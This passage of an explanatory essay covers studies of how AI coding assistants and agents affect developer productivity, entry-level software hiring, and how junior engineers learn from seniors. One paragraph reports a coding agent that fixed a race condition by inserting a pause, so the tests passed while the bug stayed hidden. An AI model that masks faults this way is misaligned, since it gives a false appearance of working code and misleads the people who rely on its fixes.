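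Part of the increase came from less human review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which the company undid changes stayed flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that rate would not reflect slower damage such as code that is hard to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

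Microsoft's records show an effect of a similar order of magnitude. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 engineers there for 43 weeks of 2025. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it. The comparison holds coding time constant, so the difference is not just due to people using AI more in weeks when they work longer. As a check, Heilman and colleagues also looked at Copilot use in Word, Teams and other office programs, which barely predicted pull requests.

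In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's early-2026 rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two agents that engineers run by typing commands. Over four months, adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than forecast from non-adopters' records. These engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is on top of any gain from the older assistants. Everyone who wrote the two papers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

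### Juniors or seniors?

The first trials suggested that AI helps inexperienced people most. Peng and colleagues found signs that less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers much larger experiments, in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave an autocomplete tool to a random subset of developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed about 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, less experienced developers adopted the tool more often and gained more from it. A likely reason is that autocomplete supplies details beginners don't yet know, such as the exact wording of a command or the usual way to call a library.

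Using an agent well depends largely on describing the job and checking the result, and senior engineers have had more practice at both. One experienced engineer in Microsoft's internal survey doubted that juniors could use the agents as effectively, because juniors do not yet know what they are missing.

The evidence on agents only partly supports that doubt. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised output by 27% for engineers below senior level, 42% for seniors and 39% for the staff engineers above them, but the gap between seniors and those below them is not statistically significant. By contrast, among those who took up the agents in Microsoft's rollout, junior engineers gained more than mid-level ones, as did higher-level managers. Engineers in their first year at the company had an especially large gain. Murphy-Hill and colleagues distrust that figure, even after leaving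 out people with less than six months' service, because new hires produce more each month anyway as they settle in. Junior engineers' odds of trying Copilot CLI were also 13% to 14% lower than those of mid-level colleagues.

Other evidence suggests that AI helps experienced developers more. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits. They estimate that AI raised quarterly output by 3.6%, and that the benefits went to experienced, senior-level developers. Their estimate covers all kinds of AI-written code, so we can infer little from it about agents specifically.

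In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. These groups reflect activity rather than experience, so the larger gain may not have gone to beginners. A senior engineer who rarely publishes code in public would count as inactive, and a student who does so daily would count as active.

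A systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), similarly concludes that juniors appear to benefit more, but that findings for seniors conflict and there is no consensus. So agents have not clearly reversed the early pattern of larger gains for juniors, but that pattern is no longer dependable, and a firm that hired juniors because of it would be taking a risk.

A larger percentage gain for juniors can still mean fewer additional pull requests. For example, a 27% rise on ten pull requests a month adds 2.7, while a 20% rise on twenty adds four. Each additional pull request also needs checking, often by a senior, so part of a junior's measured gain may use up a senior's time, which a count of the junior's pull requests leaves out.

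### From productivity to jobs

People draw opposite conclusions from the same productivity figures. Some say that if each engineer does 30% more, firms will need fewer engineers. Others reply that cheaper software will lead customers to want much more of it. In standard economics, the effect on jobs depends on how much demand grows as the price falls.

Let *A* be the factor by which output per engineer rises, so a 30% gain means *A* = 1.3. A firm with 100 engineers then needs 100/1.3, or about 77, to produce the same software. If wages stay the same and competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving, the price of software falls by the same factor, to about 77% of its old level.

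Customers then buy more. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly they respond: at *e* = 1, a 1% fall in price brings roughly a 1% rise in the quantity sold. In general, sales rise by a factor of *A*^*e*. Since each engineer also produces *A* times as much, the number of engineers the firm needs changes by

*A*^*e* / *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

At *e* = 0.5, sales rise by 14%, too little to keep everyone busy, so the firm needs 88 engineers, about 12% fewer. At *e* = 1.5, sales rise by 48% and the firm needs 114, about 14% more. At *e* = 1, sales rise just enough that the firm needs the same number of engineers as before.

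Each premise can fail. *A* has to describe software that customers will pay for, and the result depends heavily on how it is measured. The results above use the 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found. With their figure for commits, *A* is 2.8, and the same two elasticities give a fall of 40% or a rise of 67%. Commits are the wrong measure here because customers don't buy them. Their elasticity of substitution of 0.25 describes how code and human effort combine in production, not how customers behave, though it is easy to confuse with *e*.

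None of these studies measures *e*. Many apps were already free, so a fall in the cost of making them could not make them cheaper. The flat ratings in app stores therefore may not mean that people want little more software than they already have.

The formula also leaves out the cost of AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If an engineer costs the firm $15,000 a month (an assumed figure), the AI adds nearly 6% to that cost, so the price of software falls less. With this included, the 14% rise in jobs at *e* = 1.5 shrinks to about 5%, and the 12% fall at *e* = 0.5 grows to about 15%. Employment would also be lower if firms kept the saving as profit, because prices would fall less or not at all. Timing matters too, because a firm can stop hiring this month, while new demand for software may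 take years to build up.

Finally, the formula treats all engineers alike, so it cannot be used to predict who gets the jobs. If 30 of the 100 engineers are juniors and the firm grows to 114, as in the optimistic case, but cuts the junior share to 20%, only 23 juniors remain, about a quarter fewer. The share depends on which tasks AI takes over and on who has to check the results. A large productivity gain for juniors doesn't protect them either, since a firm could use it to get the same work from fewer of them, as in Rost and Stephany's first mechanism.

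*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that when firms adopted GitHub Copilot, they hired fewer juniors into coding-heavy jobs, while their hiring of experienced workers into those jobs stayed fairly flat. One explanation it offers is that coding is easier to separate from the rest of a junior's job than from the rest of an experienced worker's. In that case, AI could replace junior hires even if it made both groups more productive.

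## Whether entry-level hiring has fallen because of AI

The fall in junior hiring at firms that adopted Copilot is part of a wider pattern. Since late 2022, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most, while employment of older people in those occupations has grown. The pattern is strong in payroll records and weaker in national surveys, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused. Most of their studies cover hundreds of occupations, including software development.

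### Exposure, employment, hiring and vacancies

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. The most common measure comes from a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks from a standard US list of what each occupation involves. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. If a model alone could halve the time for four and would need additional software for another four, the occupation scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A high score means that AI could speed up much of the work, but not that employers use AI or would cut staff if they did.

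Anthropic's Economic Index measures actual use of Claude by matching conversations to occupational tasks and sorting them into two groups. In automation, the person hands the task over, for example by asking Claude to reformat a document. In augmentation, the person works on the task with Claude, for example by asking it to check a database query they have written. Pasting error messages back until a script runs counts as automation, so a good deal of ordinary programming does too.

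Studies of entry-level jobs also measure different things. Employment is the number of people in a job at one moment, hiring is the number who start during a period, and vacancies are the posts that employers advertise. A firm with 100 juniors might normally hire 30 a year to replace the 30 who leave or are promoted. If it hires 20 one year and 25 leave or are promoted, hiring falls by a third but junior employment falls by 5%. Vacancies are a less reliable measure of hiring, since an employer can advertise a post and never fill it.

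These numbers alone don't establish a cause. Something other than AI may have hurt young people in exposed jobs at the same time. To attribute a fall to AI, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, using less exposed occupations, older workers or firms that did not adopt AI as comparisons. Much of the dispute is about whether those comparisons are fair.

### The payroll records

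The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025, revised August 2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms with more than 26 million workers in total. Because firms join and leave ADP, they kept only those present in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and divided them into fifths.

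Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. There is no sign of mass displacement for workers of all ages combined.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure combines these two numbers. For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall is

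1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

or 19%. This is easy to misread as a 19% fall in employment. The actual fall was 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in other jobs, such as home health aide. Had exposed jobs merely stood still, the shortfall would have been 9%. For the age group as a whole, the two trends nearly cancelled out, and total employment fell by 1.9%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of jobs grew by about 10%, about as much as in less exposed jobs. The gap for young workers has widened from 15% in data through July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the charts monthly, and its release of 21 October 2026 still shows the gap.

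The same release shows that employment has fallen sharply among software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown in the older ones. The often-quoted fall of about 20% among young developers, which the newsletter writer Yesha Sivan dates from October 2022 to July 2025, is a plain fall in one occupation with no comparison group, so it is not the same measure as the 19% figure. Young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, although the difference later shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut hiring mainly among lower-paid engineers, which would raise average pay even if nobody's pay rose.

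Firms reduced young employment mostly by hiring fewer people, so the change mainly affects those looking for entry-level jobs. Separation rates, which measure how many workers leave or lose their jobs, fell among the young, and they fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in others. If firms had been dismissing juniors to replace them with AI, separations in the exposed occupations should have risen.

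Employment growth also varied with the type of AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by their overall Claude use and by how much of that use was automation or complementary. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4 points lower among 26- to 30-year-olds, and nearly the same among workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relation to young people's employment but was associated with growth about 2 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49.

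A general slump in white-collar hiring would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved. But tasks that people can easily hand to Claude may also be easy for firms to send abroad. Differences between US states also point to AI. In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. But the states that use Claude most may also have the most technology firms, which had problems of their own.

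### How much the gap shrinks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap in employment growth between those most and least exposed to AI. The table gives this gap for people aged 22 to 25, comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms that ADP has covered since 2018. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

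| Allowing for | Gap, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for education changes the estimated gap the most. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, and graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling, or the graduate job market weakened for some reason other than AI, the smaller gap that remains after controlling for education is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. In that case, AI would affect graduates' jobs more, and controlling for education would hide some of that effect. We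 can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right, so the two estimates are best read as the ends of a range.

National surveys give a weaker result. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of it. In professional, information and financial services, the group that includes most software companies, the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The finding is therefore more reliable for software than for the whole economy.

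The timing of the decline raises another doubt. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024 once each firm's overall changes in employment are allowed for. The three economists think other factors explain at least part of the earlier decline, which fits the fact that AI tools offered little more than autocomplete and chat in early 2023. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the August revision, reports that after improvements to the data, estimates that allow for firms' overall changes in employment still point downwards but depend more on the exact method.

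### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure measures describe occupations, so they cannot show whether the firms that cut junior hiring are the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to identify the firms using AI directly. The paper's May 2026 version combines job adverts with LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 US firms, covering 2015 to March 2025.

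They searched 198.8 million job adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They call these posts "GenAI integrator" roles and count any firm that advertised at least one as an adopter. By this measure, 10,433 firms had adopted AI, making up 3.7% of firms and 16% of employment. They separated juniors from seniors using a classification by the data company Revelio Labs, based on job titles, work history and age.

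From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. In early 2023, it began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had followed the trend at other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing with no break. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as poor sales, also gave a relative decline of about 9%. At adopters, junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed ones, while senior employment in the same occupations continued to rise.

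As in the payroll records, the change came through hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than the comparison implied, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in hiring as about 80% of the earlier average of 5.06 a quarter, but that average appears to cover all firms, most of which are small. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the fall is closer to 25% of their junior hiring. The smaller figure also fits the employment result, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter comes to about 17 over six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

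The main objection is that adopters differ from other firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. About 24% of them are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms, and 47% of their juniors work in highly exposed occupations, compared with 22%. Anything that hurt large technology firms in 2023 could therefore look like an effect of AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that the two groups followed similar trends for years beforehand, and that their comparison of juniors with seniors allows for trends specific to each industry. But firms within an industry can still differ, and a company that hired AI specialists in 2023 may already have been planning to hire fewer beginners.

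The decline also begins suspiciously early. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator advert before 2023, and about 400 a month were still doing so throughout 2024, so many "adopters" had not yet adopted AI when their junior employment started to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also aligned firms by the date of their first advert. Junior employment was flat relative to other firms for the eight quarters before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is a better test of cause, though an advert is only a rough guide to when a firm starts using AI. The data miss firms whose staff use ChatGPT without any specialist, which probably makes the measured effect too small. The records end in March 2025, so they capture little of the effect of the coding agents that engineers now use.

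### Rival explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire fewer people, including beginners, when borrowing costs more. This timing makes interest rates a serious candidate for explaining the fall in entry-level hiring. However, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Allowing for interest rates barely changes the gap in the payroll data, and the gap has kept widening since rates peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that junior employment at firms that adopted AI had reacted more strongly than at other firms to unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021.

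These replies are good but incomplete. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a measure of interest-rate sensitivity that comes from pre-2020 data, mostly reflects goods-producing industries, and does not distinguish young workers from older ones. A software company that depends on investors' money may have been much more sensitive to rates in 2022 than this measure implies.

Remote work could explain part of the fall in entry-level hiring, because people can often do the jobs most exposed to AI from home, and firms may be reluctant to hire beginners to work remotely. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and the falling junior share of hires is much weaker once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same remote-work data and copied the method as closely as possible, but still found that AI exposure predicted a decline.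 They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and defined "junior" by job, while their own study used payroll records and defined it by age. Employment of young workers also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

The effects of AI and remote work are harder to separate in software, because nearly all programming is exposed to AI and can be done remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research finding that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt AI, so the two may work together.

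Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall had undone the boom by November 2022. A post-pandemic correction should have stopped there, but the fall continued for more than three years, adding another 17 points.

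The pattern also holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, which is evidence against a technology slump as the explanation for the whole economy. This is weaker evidence about software engineers, because leaving them out shows only that other occupations have the same problem. Software had its own difficulties before coding agents existed. ADP Research found that US employment of software developers was lower at the start of 2024 than at the start of 2018. A 2022 change in US tax law also made developers more expensive by stopping firms from deducting the full cost of software development immediately.

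Young people usually suffer most when firms stop hiring, since they have no existing job to keep. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines whether the recent pattern is special to AI by looking for it in earlier downturns. Using US government data on employment by industry and state up to the end of 2025, it measures how far employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell behind in the industries now considered exposed to AI, then subtracts the same measure for people aged 35 to 44. The relative decline was about 16% in the recent period, 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–2009 recession, both of which came before ChatGPT.

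A relative fall among young workers in exposed industries therefore does not by itself show that AI is the cause. In the earlier downturns, however, older workers also lost jobs in these industries, while this time their employment rose slightly, though the estimate is imprecise. The recent gap is also unusually large for a period without a recession. But when Meng and Chen randomly relabelled which industries within each broad sector counted as exposed, a result this extreme came up about 12% of the time. Their newer household survey data, which run to September 2026, also show a relative decline, but its size depends heavily on the method. It is about 12% when they add up national totals and only 2% when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

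Some observers argue that firms have offshored junior work to cheaper countries, an argument that Hosseini and Lichtinger note but do not test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that offshoring cannot fully explain the declines, because they also occur in jobs that require physical presence. That inference is fair for bank tellers, but it is weak evidence about software developers, whose work a firm could send to another country as easily as to an AI agent. Of the rival explanations, offshoring is the one these studies test least for software.

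Firms may have cut junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do soon. Leaving a post unfilled costs less than dismissing someone a year later, so a firm that expects to automate a job has a reason to stop hiring for it now. Hosseini and Lichtinger built a model of this behaviour to explain why the decline began only months after ChatGPT appeared. Executives' mentions of AI in calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, and several large firms publicly linked changes in hiring to AI. German managers surveyed by Rost and Stephany expected to hire fewer entry-level staff because of AI.

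In this account, AI did cause the fall, but by changing what managers expected, and it need not have done any of the work the missing juniors would have done. If managers expected too much, they will find work undone and start hiring again. But if agents have since become able to do the work, as the evidence on junior tickets suggests, hiring may stay low. Hosseini and Lichtinger say that their data cannot test this account directly.

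### Studies that find little or nothing

Several studies that seem to contradict the Stanford results measure different outcomes. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relation between AI exposure and total US employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little change in total employment, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample. Fairlie and Wu, whose 2026 study Rost and Stephany summarise, found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. That finding suggests that most graduates who miss out on entry-level jobs find other work, but it doesn't rule out a fall in junior programming jobs, since a graduate who takes a shop job instead is not counted as unemployed.

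In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative link between AI exposure and employment among people aged 20 to 29, but it was not statistically significant once they accounted for remote work and the recession, which they regard as the main cause. Germany's weak economy makes a small effect of AI hard to detect, so the result supports the recession explanation more strongly than it rules out an effect of AI. Ando and colleagues, using job adverts from 110 economies, found that adverts for exposed occupations declined after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. Rost and Stephany report both results.

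The Danish findings are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that AI has reduced entry-level hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern there as in the United States, but the changes at individual firms had no relation to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If AI were replacing juniors, firms that promoted it should have cut more. Encouragement may be a poor measure of use, because employees adopt these tools whether or not their employer promotes them. Or firms may be cutting hiring because of what they expect AI to do, which would also affect firms that have not adopted it. Neither explanation is proved, and the simplest reading is that something other than AI caused much of the Danish pattern.

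In Sweden, by contrast, Lodefalk and colleagues compared occupations within the same employers and found that after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 5.5% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of those over 50 rose slightly. This gap is much smaller than the American one. In France, according to Meng and Chen, Palladino and colleagues found that firms gave young people fewer permanent contracts in highly exposed jobs but also ended fewer of them. Because fewer ended contracts offset fewer new ones, a large fall in hiring can leave the number of young people in work almost the same.

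Studies of software hiring disagree on whether AI has reduced entry-level hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* reports a fall in junior hiring, but Baird and colleagues, cited by Meng and Chen, found that Copilot adoption was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Growing firms may both buy new tools and hire more people, which could explain the positive result, and firms that are cutting costs may do the reverse. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Crane and Soto found employment growth among programmers of all ages to be about 3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT than before it, even after accounting for how the industries that employ them were doing.

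These results make it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in exposed US jobs, and more so since 2024 than before. They do not support attributing the whole 19% to AI. The education and firm-level checks are consistent with an effect of half that size or less, and the Danish result with an even smaller one. For software developers, the overall fall is larger and the case that AI contributed is stronger, because agents can do so much of their work. But the case for other causes is also stronger, because developers were unusually exposed to the technology slump, remote work and offshoring at the same time.

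### What a causal test would need

Better statistics of the same kind would help only a little. Meng and Chen argue that researchers need records from individual employers of whom they hired, which departures they chose not to replace, and whose contracts they ended, linked to a measure of AI use taken before those decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match ADP's data to outside information about AI use because the data hide firms' identities. Hosseini and Lichtinger could identify firms but had to infer AI use from job adverts.

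Even with perfect records, it would be hard to tell whether AI reduced hiring, because firms choose whether to adopt it and that choice may be related to their hiring plans. A convincing test needs some firms to get the tools for unrelated reasons. Researchers could recruit several hundred software companies, give a randomly chosen half of them agents and the budget to run them, make the rest wait a year, and compare how many juniors each half hires. Cui and colleagues randomised access to autocomplete among individual developers and counted completed tasks. A study of hiring would have to randomise teams or firms, because they make the hiring decisions.

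Expectations would still be a problem for such a trial. A company that knows it will get agents next year may stop hiring juniors today, and the two halves would then look alike even if AI were the reason both had cut back. Researchers could partly deal with this by asking managers, before the draw, how many juniors they would hire with agents and without them. The comparison would also miss effects that spread between firms. If companies with agents win customers from companies without them, juniors at the losing firms may lose their jobs, and the trial would count those losses as a benefit of AI. Researchers would need to follow the whole market for long enough that any extra demand for software had time to appear.

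## How engineers learn from more experienced colleagues

Much of what senior engineers know is not written down, and newcomers learn it by working beside them. A firm that hires fewer juniors interrupts that process. How much the firm loses depends on what engineers learn from one another at work, and on whether they could learn it from AI instead.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

Codified knowledge is written down, so people can learn it from documents. Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, and people mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it. The distinction goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognise a face among a thousand without being able to explain how. The economist Enrique Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational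 Transmission of Knowledge*, adds that the two kinds depend on each other, because people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to a real case.

A team's style guide is codified knowledge. If it requires function names to start with a verb, a new hire can comply on the first day, and a program can check the result. If it calls for "short functions", the engineer has to judge when splitting a function would make the code harder to follow, which the guide can't specify.

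Knowledge of which changes are risky is mostly tacit. A senior engineer may approve one ten-line change at a glance and hold another for a day of testing, because it touches code that runs only at the end of the month and the last two people to edit that code broke something. The engineer can give those reasons when asked, but a list of such reasons would not let a newcomer sort the next fifty changes correctly.

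The reason an odd piece of code exists can be neither tacit nor written down. For example, a billing system might round prices strangely because one large customer's accounting software once rejected anything else. One sentence could explain this, so the knowledge is not tacit in Polanyi's sense. But if nobody wrote that sentence, a newcomer can learn the reason only by asking someone who was there, just as with tacit knowledge. The difference matters for AI because better notes could preserve the reason for the rounding but not an experienced engineer's sense of risk.

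### Naur's theory of a program

The best-known argument that documents cannot convey a program's design is *Programming as Theory Building*, by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985). Naur held that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the real world each piece of code deals with and why the piece is the way it is. When asked for a new feature, the programmer can see how it resembles something the program already does, and so where it belongs.

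Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and a promise of personal advice. When group B showed its draft additions to group A, several major ones ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. Instead, they used patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. Group A saw the problem instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

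Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". A new programmer has to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student plays under a teacher's guidance. If none of those people are left, he thought, a new team would often do better to throw the code away and solve the problem afresh.

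Naur had little evidence for this, only a few cases that he had lived through or heard about from participants. Part of his reasoning is also out of date. He argued that nobody can reduce the relevant similarities to rules, which in 1985 seemed to mean that no machine could recognize them. Language models learn from examples without anyone stating the rules, so this argument no longer shows that an AI system could not grasp much of a program's design. The rest of his reasoning is better supported. A program's theory includes facts about the world outside the code, such as what one customer's accounting software would accept. An agent can read all the billing code and work out exactly how it rounds without finding out why. The project instructions that developers now keep for their agents are the same kind of documentation that group B had.

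### How know-how passes from one engineer to another

When two engineers look for a bug together, the junior sees which causes the senior suspects and in what order. Suppose a payment fails a few times a day for no obvious reason. The junior reads the error message, while the senior asks what else was running at that moment and guesses that two processes are changing the same record at once, a fault called a race condition. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Russinovich and Hanselman, describes a coding agent that responded to such a fault by inserting a short pause, which hid the bug without removing it. The paper warns that an inexperienced developer might accept this fix if the tests then passed. A junior who has watched a senior trace a similar bug has a reason to distrust it.

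A review comment teaches more when it gives the reason for a change. "Move this check earlier" improves one pull request, but adding "because by this point we have already charged the card" also helps the junior engineer with the next one. Watching senior engineers make a decision teaches things that reviews rarely cover. When two seniors argue over whether to split a database, the code will eventually reflect their choice, but only the people who heard the argument know what worried them about the option they rejected and what would change their minds.

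*Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger, describes how newcomers learn by joining a "community of practice", a group of people who do the same work. They start with real but low-risk jobs at its edge and move towards the centre as they improve. Its examples include apprentice tailors in Liberia, who began with buttons and hems, went on to sewing, and only then cut the cloth, where mistakes were most expensive. By then they had handled many finished garments and knew what the pieces had to become. Small tickets serve much the same purpose for junior engineers.

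In Lave and Wenger's account, apprentices must be able to see skilled work as well as do simple work. They describe supermarket meat departments laid out so that apprentices at the wrapping machine could not watch experienced butchers cut. Those apprentices had jobs and colleagues but little chance to learn the trade. A junior engineer on a team could end up in a similar position if their tickets go straight to an agent and their pull requests get only automated comments.

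### Engineers who sat near their teammates

These accounts describe how learning happens, but they don't measure it. The best measurements for software engineers come from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), which followed engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams at the headquarters sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team was split often depended on which desks were free when someone joined. When the offices closed in March 2020, everybody worked remotely and this difference in proximity disappeared.

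The researchers could therefore compare how the two kinds of team changed. Their data up to December 2020 cover 1,055 engineers, 29,809 code changes and 174,014 review comments. While the offices were open, engineers whose team sat together received 1.92 (23.9%) more comments on each change than engineers on split teams. After the offices closed, the gap shrank to 0.57 comments. The drop of 1.35 comments is the estimated effect of losing proximity. Comparing each engineer with their own earlier record raises the estimate to 1.47 comments, or 18.3%.

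Comments from people outside the team changed similarly for the two groups, which suggests that the teams that sat together did not simply have harder projects before the closure. External engineers rated a sample of 5,377 comments, and a model trained on their ratings estimated that useful kinds of comments fell by 21% to 23%, more than comments overall.

Having a teammate ten minutes' walk away reduced feedback as much as having one several states away. The firm's teams usually held their daily meeting by video if one member was elsewhere, and people who still sat side by side exchanged 14.5% less feedback when a teammate was in another building. Proximity mattered most to engineers with the most to learn. New engineers whose teams had sat together lost 2.03 more comments per change than new engineers on split teams, and the gap for young engineers was 2.47. The gap was 3.71 for women and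 1.01 for men, partly because women asked fewer people for feedback once they could not do so in person. Emanuel and colleagues could detect no effect for engineers who were neither young nor new.

More comments may not mean more learning, so the study also measured code quality. When the firm asked staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teammates were in the same city became 2.2 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to add files that were deleted within six months (the average was 15%). They also became 1.4 points less likely to make a change that colleagues had to reverse immediately (the average was 3.5%). Young engineers and recent hires accounted for most of the gains. The results are statistically significant, but not by a wide margin, and the study had to adjust for the fact that people on scattered teams tended to be older and to have been at the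 firm longer.

Engineers who had sat with their team before the pandemic still wrote better code when everyone was at home and received similar amounts of feedback, which suggests that the skill lasted. They were 2.37 percentage points less likely to write code that was soon deleted and 3.09 points less likely to introduce a serious bug, and the longer they had sat together, the better their code was. The gap in bugs is nearly as large as the average rate, so its exact size is somewhat doubtful. Other employers seem to have noticed the difference. By the end of the office closure, almost a quarter of the engineers from teams that had sat together had left for better jobs, compared with a sixth of those from split teams.

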